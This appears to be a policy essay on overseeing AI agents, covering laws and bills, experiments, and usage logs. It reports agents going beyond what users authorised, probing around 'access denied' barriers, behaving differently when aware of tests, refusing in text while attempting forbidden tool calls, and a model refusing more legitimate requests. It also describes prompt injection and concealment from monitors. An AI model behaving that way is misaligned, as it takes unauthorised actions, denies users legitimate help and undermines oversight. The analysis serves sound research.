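Suppose text planted by a hotel tricks a travel company's AI agent into booking the penthouse. If the company reported this quickly, every other travel company could block the trick. But a report may bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so the company has reasons to keep quiet. Reporting rules also need a threshold for seriousness, and any threshold leaves out some small harms that add up.

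Shutdown limits the damage from an agent that is still running. The user can cancel one task, the travel company can switch off its agent, and the developer can stop the model for every customer. A wider shutdown interrupts more agents that were working properly and will leave some of their users with a flight and no hotel, which is a reason to have partial measures. The Berkeley standards call for withdrawing particular permissions when an agent crosses a limit, with a full manual shutdown as the last resort and an investigation before anyone turns the agent back on.

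Stopping an agent does not reverse payments it has already made. It also does not reliably stop any other agents involved because, as Chan and colleagues point out, no method exists for telling when one agent has created another. A developer's off-switch also does not work on other people's copies of an open-weight model.

### Law in force and law postponed

The fact that a law requires an oversight measure is not evidence that the measure works. For example, a developer can comply with a duty to provide a stop button even if its agent usually makes a payment before anyone can press the button.

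The European Union has gone furthest in making oversight a legal duty. Its AI Act classifies systems mainly by use and has no separate category for agents. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, the developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. These rules would cover an agent that rejects job applicants but generally not one that books hotels.

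The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The oversight rules are therefore enacted but not yet binding, though some related duties already apply. Since August 2025, for instance, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

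The United Kingdom has no such statute, and DRCF's March 2026 paper says it is not a statement of policy, but it is a useful guide to laws already in force. The four regulators agree that agents fall under existing rules and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it. The data protection regulator requires traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. The financial regulator expects firms to show that their agents deliver good outcomes for customers. A single shopping assistant could fall under data protection, network security, financial, online safety and consumer law at the same time. A British travel company therefore already has legal duties, but its only guidance on human approval is DRCF's advice to set a threshold, for which there is no official figure.

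### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life and equip users to act responsibly. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions. It also recommends regularly checking whether human oversight is effective, which should be a more common recommendation.

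The Singapore Consensus, which came out six months later with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is instead a non-binding scientific document with a companion report on managing agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the evidence for their ten principles uneven, with practices for groups of agents still largely at the research stage. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. If so, more voluntary guidance is unlikely to solve the problem.

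American banks have less guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued SR 26-2, which covers how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. Joshi and colleagues point out that its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, but that banks are still responsible for governing whatever the guidance leaves out. A bank that lets an agent approve refunds must therefore control it, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify what adequate control would be.

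The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, has begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative to fill such gaps. The initiative is still preparing its standards, and companies generally don't have to follow NIST standards unless a law or contract requires it. Joshi and colleagues add that existing standards tend to state an objective, such as preventing unauthorised actions, and leave each company to decide how to meet it.

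### Three bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress introduced three bills on agents between July and September 2026. None of them is law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. The detailed wording is in the June discussion draft, which would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month to admit agents that users have authorised. An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The provider's own declaration could be enough to register, and the FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to carry out an evaluation. Because access would depend on registration and not on passing the evaluation, an agent could apparently work for months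 before anyone had checked it.

Each agent would owe its user a set of duties that no contract could waive:

- It must protect the user's data and use it only for the services the user has delegated.
- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.
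- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.
- It must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission.

Tech Policy Press describes one target of the bill as "double agents", assistants that work for the platform at the user's expense. The duties would also cover more ordinary failures. A $900 room probably goes against the reasonable expectations of a user who had $250 in mind, and the provider could not avoid responsibility by writing into its terms that the user accepts any price. But the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice", so one bad booking might have no consequences for the provider. Another weakness is that users may tell the agent to delete the records, and an injured third party has no right to see them.

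Davis Wright Tremaine identifies a larger gap: the bill assumes that agents enter a platform through a separate interface and does not address agents that operate the user's own browser and appear to the website as the user. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, the bill leaves harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes to a working group of federal agencies. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it.

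Unlike Warner's bill, which bases its requirements on what an agent can access, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) bases them on the size of the model and the company. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off particular users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

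Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

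The thresholds for an incident are inconsistent. An agent that overcharged 100,000 travellers by $650 each would cause $65 million in damage and still not meet the second test. The fourth test has no minimum harm, so read literally, it would cover a single agent that followed a planted instruction to book a penthouse. The department could revise by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident.

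Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. It could not issue an order based only on a credible warning. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, which may make companies more candid but would keep useful warnings from other deployers.

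Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill, but the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization Review, 2026). It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the breach, since the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The government could respond that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left their controlled environment.

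Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on September 9. It would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, lists a continuous inventory of agents, verification of who built and operates each one, real-time monitoring, and the ability to revoke an agent's access at any time. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, also reports tamper-proof logs and a one-year deadline for NIST. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply them when buying and deploying agents. Some of the bill's supporters, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security products,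 which is a reason to watch who writes the standards, though it doesn't make them a bad idea.

The bills cover different measures, as a comparison with the EU's postponed duties shows.

| Measure | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | AI AGENT Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Not specified | FTC may set the scope of access for particular kinds of business | None | Standards for allowing or denying access |
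| Human approval | Only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match | Only before the agent passes its authority to another company's agent | None | Not listed |
| Logs | Required | Required, for the user | Company preserves data after an emergency order | Standards for tamper-proof logs |
| Monitoring | Deployer monitors the system in use | None | None | Standards for real-time monitoring |
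| Identifiers | None for agents | Registration, and standards for verifying identity | None | Standards for verifying builder and operator |
| Incident reports | Developer reports serious incidents | Platforms report suspected security violations | Within 15 days | Not listed |
| Shutdown | A person must be able to stop the system | User or platform can withdraw access | Required | Standards for revoking access |

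None of the four would by itself make an agent ask for approval before paying for a hotel room. Nearly every list of good practice includes human approval, but legislators have mostly let deployers decide whether to require it. They may have good reason, since an approval rule that suits a $900 room would be absurd for a $3 bus ticket.

The US bills will lapse if they do not pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the session ends. In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy announced a separate kill switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable at that point for a vote on any of the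 Senate's AI bills. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and President Trump has threatened to veto bills they lead. However, Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes AI as one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate.

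## Experiments on agents and on the people who supervise them

Whether human approval should be left to deployers depends on how often agents do things they shouldn't and how often the people approving their actions notice a problem. Researchers can test both. Some give a model the same harmful request in a chatbot setting and in an agent setting, or give an agent an ordinary task and count the actions nobody asked for. Others have people supervise an agent and record which of the agent's mistakes those people catch.

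### The same request in a chat and with tools

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other serious harm. Most of that training uses conversations, so a model that refuses to write a threatening email may still send one when it has access to a mailbox.

The early comparisons used models that are now obsolete. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 harmful requests and worded each for a chatbot and, with as few changes as possible, for an agent with a web browser. The agents worked mostly on imitation websites, where they could not hurt anyone. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) used 110 tasks, in areas such as fraud and harassment, that an agent could finish only by using several tools. It also turned most of the tasks into similar requests for a written answer.

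Two experiments from October 2026 tested newer models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests that came with a picture. They tested the models without tools and with tools for examining the picture, such as zooming in or extracting text. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models into five existing agents for scientific work and sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. They counted a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

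The table gives the share of harmful requests that some of these models went along with.

| Experiment | Model | As a chatbot | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12% | 74% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| Takehi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Takehi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
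| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.2 in the agent DrugAgent | 2% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.2 in the agent STELLA | 2% | 2% |

The experiments used different requests and defined failure differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Adding tools usually made a model less likely to refuse, but the size of the effect varied widely. All 11 models that Takehi and colleagues tested refused less often with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Those tools only let the models examine an image more closely, so the result reflects what the models were willing to do, not how much damage they could cause.

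The last two rows matter most for regulation. DrugAgent and STELLA both used GPT-5.2, but a developer that tested the model alone could not have known that one of them would comply with most of the requests. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of DrugAgent's scaffolding is responsible. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, a 2026 study, found a similar effect when it gave agents that operate a computer instructions that looked innocent but led to harm. Claude models refused far more often than the others when they controlled the computer directly, but inside larger agent frameworks even cautious models generally went ahead with about 95% or more of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Testing the model's safety is therefore a poor substitute for testing the finished agent, which often only the deployer can do.

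Running inside an agent seems to raise harmful compliance less in newer models. Inside DrugAgent, it rose by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna. For GPT-6 Luna, it did not rise in any of the five agents. Each request is worth two points and another AI model judged the answers, so small differences mean little, but the difference between these models is large. The improvement holds only for plainly worded requests, and GPT-6 Luna still did worse as an agent against a determined attacker.

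An agent that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still lack the skill to finish it, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored how much of each task an agent completed. When GPT-4o did not refuse, it scored about 90% on the harmful tasks, the same as on harmless versions of them, so within the test only refusal held it back. The tools were simulated and the tasks fairly easy, however, and GPT-4o might well have failed at a real fraud.

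In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models the same 384 harmful requests twice, first in plain chat and then with tools for jobs such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. Each model made a forbidden tool call on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. Unlike the chat versions, the second versions named particular tools, which may have nudged the models into using them.

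Command R 7B had the lowest of those figures because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. It also didn't use its tools on most harmless requests. A model like this looks safe because it is a poor agent, and it could become more dangerous as its developer improves it.

An agent can refuse a request in its written answer and still try to carry it out with a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran six leading models more than 17,000 times, often with prompts meant to trick them, and found cases of this in all six. A supervisor who read only the agent's messages would have missed these attempts.

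### Why tools weaken refusals

Agents may refuse fewer harmful requests than chatbots partly because of an unintended effect of formatting. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They then added the parts of an agent's instructions one at a time and measured a signal inside the model that earlier research had linked to refusal. They scored how well the signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

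The score was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the full agent. Most of the drop came when Pan and colleagues added the tool descriptions, which agents normally receive in a rigid, computer-readable format. Rewriting the same descriptions as ordinary text brought the score up to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised the score only to 0.776, and a chatbot prompt of similar length with no tools scored 0.916. The format therefore seems to matter more than the tools' meaning or the length of the prompt. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches a model to associate this format with taking action.

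Their remedy is to have the model judge each request with plain-text descriptions first, and to show it the formatted ones only if the request passes. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and left the agents about as capable at their tasks. If other researchers can repeat the result, a good part of the gap between chatbots and agents is easy to remove.

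Takehi and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the original request gets buried as tool results accumulate. They took requests that a model had refused without tools and found that failures became more common as it made more tool calls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that is going to refuse needs no more tool calls, so refusals would cluster in short runs anyway. Their second test is more convincing because they controlled the change themselves. They repeated the request just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6%. They also gave models a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture, and the failure rate was almost the same as with a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). Using a tool apparently weakens refusals more than the tool's output does.

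Neither account is complete. When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal in their models to its level in chat, they prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and mostly by stopping the models from using tools at all.

Deployers can also tell an agent to be careful, which helps some models much more than others. In Gupta and colleagues' test, safety reminders cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) had already reported modest gains from such reminders in agents that look up information. Software that blocks forbidden calls is more dependable. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. This supports enforcing permissions outside the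 model.

According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests to its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refuses more legitimate ones.

### Doing more than the user asked

Most people who use an agent to book a hotel have no criminal intent, so the more relevant danger for them is overreach, in which an agent with an innocent task does something the user never authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes overreach in actions, such as phoning the airport without being asked, from overreach in data, such as reading the user's bank records to help with a travel budget. Both are easy to approve because they can look helpful.

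Testers can accidentally hide this problem. The benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) consists of harmless programming jobs that an agent can finish without exceeding its authority. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the prompt stated what the user had authorised, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had an overreach rate of 0.0%. When the researchers deleted that statement, the rate was 17.1%. A company that tests its agent with a list of permissions in the prompt may therefore find no overreach, and then sell the agent to people who never write such a list. The result also suggests that deployers could reduce overreach with little effort by having their software add the list every time.

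The survey also reports substantially more overreach in products that let an agent continue on its own than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The products differ in other ways, so the pause may not be the only reason for the difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a more direct test of the effect of asking users for approval. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval.

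| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(Each specific rate presumably covers only the tasks that tested for that outcome, which would explain why several of them are higher than the overall rate in the same column.)

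The policy removed about four-fifths of the older model's unauthorised transactions. Training had already prevented most of Astra's, so the policy mostly made a difference for payments. This is an argument for requiring approval only for purchases and similar steps, where it still has an effect. But the figures cover only the agent's behaviour, not whether a busy user would have read the request before approving it.

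In another of OpenAI's tests, agents met a barrier that they should have respected, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI switched off safeguards that might have stopped the agents in normal use. Even so, a travel company would not want an employee who tried to get around one access restriction in five.

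One reason for caution about these numbers is that OpenAI was evaluating its own product. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, which OpenAI lists among the limits on its results. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the reported rates are too low. This is a mild form of the problem Cohen and colleagues raised about very capable planners. The results also date quickly, and OpenAI has already followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

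A more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle, but it won't necessarily overreach more. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) tested this with 30 computer-security tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the limits it had been given. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points higher on staying within the limits. Two models and 30 specialised tasks can't establish a trend, but the result fits Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from capability.

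### Whether supervisors notice

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse on a monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. This tendency to let an automated system replace one's own checking is called automation bias.

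Both errors could occur in the hotel booking. A user may miss that the room is nonrefundable because the agent's summary omits this, or may approve the clearly displayed $900 price because the agent recommends the room.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. But participants were quick to trust a plan that merely looked plausible.

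That agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model by 2026 standards, and it worked in a simulation, so nobody could lose money. The model's age probably matters less than it seems to, because people have not improved along with the models, and a newer model's bad plans are likely to look more plausible. The simulation could have made participants either more or less careful than real users. Someone spending $900 of their own might check a plan more closely than a study participant, while an employee on the fortieth approval of the day might barely check it. Records of real use are a better guide to these habits than any experiment.

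Supervisors can miss defects even when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but none of these checks could reveal a silent defect, meaning a fault that causes no visible error. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. The sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate for programmers in general. The more useful finding is that the two things an employer or auditor can most easily observe, a supervisor's activity and confidence, don't reveal whether the supervision works.

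Professional developers have similar trouble. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers supervise agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They struggled to review the code that agents wrote, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests only catch faults that their author thought of, so a developer who relies on tests the agent wrote is still trusting the agent.

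Software monitors may not make up for these weaknesses, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor too, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

Better agents could also make human supervision less effective. If an agent makes a mistake in one booking out of five, its user soon learns to read the confirmation screen. If it makes a mistake in one out of 300, the user may approve hundreds of good bookings in a row before a bad one appears, and by then be confirming without reading. Total losses would still fall, because there are fewer mistakes to miss. But the approval step would contribute less and less to that improvement while taking as much of the user's time as before.

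### Approval as protection and as an alibi

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that, on the evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies depend on. He argues that such policies are worse than useless because they create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility for the harm it causes.

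Green was writing about decisions by public bodies, but the argument applies easily to shopping agents. Suppose a travel company's agent proposes a bad purchase in 3% of bookings, and customers catch half of these when it asks them to confirm. Approval then cuts bad purchases to 1.5%. If the company removes its spending cap on the grounds that a person approves everything, and the share of bad proposals doubles to 6%, bad purchases return to 3%. But each customer has now clicked "confirm", so the company can say that they agreed to the price.

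This is a strong objection to relying on approval alone. It is weaker against approval combined with other controls, because the calculation gives a bad result only if the company relaxes another control. None of these experiments can show whether companies do that.

Defenders of approval can also reply that most approval screens are badly designed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, such as by having them decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. The participants were judging advice, not supervising an agent, but a booking screen could similarly ask the user to enter a maximum price before it shows the agent's choice.

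Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A travel company competing for customers therefore has a reason to choose a screen that people like but probably don't read. This is an argument for regulating the quality of approval instead of leaving it to the market. However, a rule that only requires a confirmation button would not help, because even the worst design would satisfy it.

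Green's own remedy addresses this more directly. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Singapore's framework for agents is milder and recommends regular checks on whether oversight is effective. A deployer could run such a check by adding a few deliberate errors to the requests sent to staff for approval and counting how many they catch. It would need to block the erroneous actions from taking effect. Staff might also become more alert once they knew about the exercise, which would be a benefit.

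## Records of how agents are used and documented

Companies that run agents have logs of people using them for their own work, with their own files and money at stake. Experimenters lack this evidence, and the companies publish little of it. The most detailed account of how much freedom users give their agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses two datasets. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that thousands of customers had built on Claude. Anthropic could not link one call to the next, so it could not use this sample to study whole tasks. The second dataset comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow sessions from start to finish, but nearly all the work is programming. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading customers' data, so Claude classified it, and Anthropic checked the classifications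 against internal data where it could.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Running time grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users allow agents less autonomy than the models could handle. That may be right, but running time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, so the later figures partly describe different people.

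Logs from outside the company show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to make their logs public. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. About one run in a thousand lasted almost an hour or longer.

OpenAI has published figures for Codex, its agent for programming and, increasingly, office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the hours that all of a person's agents worked in a day. In June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours for employees at the 99th percentile, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the product well, so their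 figures show where heavy use may be heading rather than how most people use agents. Someone with three agents running day and night can't approve each step, even if a policy requires it.

### What users approve

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

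Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), also from Anthropic, reported 97%. Many users also set up Claude Code to ask less often. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

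OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Such commands run code in the Python programming language and can do almost anything. Both companies now offer a mode in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic made its version the default on most subscription plans in August.

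### Earned trust or inattention

Rising automatic approval could mean that people have learned what an agent does well and stopped checking work that doesn't need it, or that they are tired of being asked. Anthropic has supported both readings. In February it argued that experienced users were still actively monitoring agents, and in August that an approval rate of 97% suggests many people click through by reflex. The two claims concern different habits, so they could both be true. Both are also reasons to reduce approval requests, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells agents that can work for hours without a pause.

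The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users review an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two users each approve 97%. The careful user rejects the 10 dangerous requests and 20 that are merely unhelpful, while the careless user rejects 30 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

One would also expect a high approval rate if most requests are harmless. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 needed review because they went beyond the agent's restricted work area. The reviewer was a model, so boredom does not explain why it approved 713 of them.

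Comparing different decisions by the same kind of user gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic reports that people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do object to some things, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and much of the disagreement will have nothing to do with safety.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar split within individuals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing code does not catch all the damage an action can do, such as exposing a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without a close look more often than the others,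 perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and face more requests. The respondents were mostly paid volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% is not an estimate for developers in general.

Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the lines an agent produced when it wrote virtually all the code in a session, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. The higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. But code from the sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, which suggests less scrutiny, unless those projects were riskier to begin with.

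The main evidence for earned trust is that experienced users interrupt more. Some of that increase occurs because users who have switched off permission requests can no longer stop a step by refusing it, so they have to interrupt instead. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reasons were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons clearly concerned a dangerous action.

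People with 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached that number when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five sessions a day. Users who had a bad experience early may have left long before. The curve could therefore rise even if no individual became more trusting.

Several kinds of data would help to separate trust from inattention:

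- **The same people over time, on similar tasks.** A later sample from Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions but also about 235,000 people, or fewer than two sessions each, which is too few to see anyone's habits change.
- **What users stop checking.** Someone who lets an agent edit files freely but still confirms every payment is using judgement. Someone who waives both may not be.
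- **Time spent on each answer.** A user who approves a $900 payment as quickly as a request to open a file probably hasn't read either.
- **Catch rates for planted errors.** Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid testers, whose catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a sign of fatigue.
- **Harm after the switch.** If trust is earned, users who turn on automatic approval should suffer no more damage on comparable work than they did before.

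Anthropic has published something close to the last of these, though it compares manual approval with its reviewing model, not with unchecked automatic approval. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those with the reviewing model. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work. Also, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, flagging more trivial problems in one mode would lower that mode's percentage without any gain in safety.

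Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The records support this, since a rule that makes people click "approve" almost automatically dozens or hundreds of times a day protects very little. But they don't show that approval is useless for rare and costly steps. Confirming a hotel payment is more like reviewing a plan, which users often reject, than like approving one of dozens of routine commands.

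### What share of actions is risky

In the sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Calls for the most complex tasks had human involvement less often (67%) than calls for the simplest (87%).

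The 0.8% is a share of actions, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action would be different. If an agent runs 50 searches and then pays for one nonrefundable room on every booking task, only 2% of its actions are irreversible, but every task includes one. The sampling method also lowers the figure, because jobs with many small steps, such as editing code, supply more of the calls.

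Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Most scored low. The riskier groups included handling reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). One of the highest scores, 6.0, went to hiding code that steals access keys, but Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so the sample may overstate some dangers. The sample also leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform, where an unusual danger might first appear.

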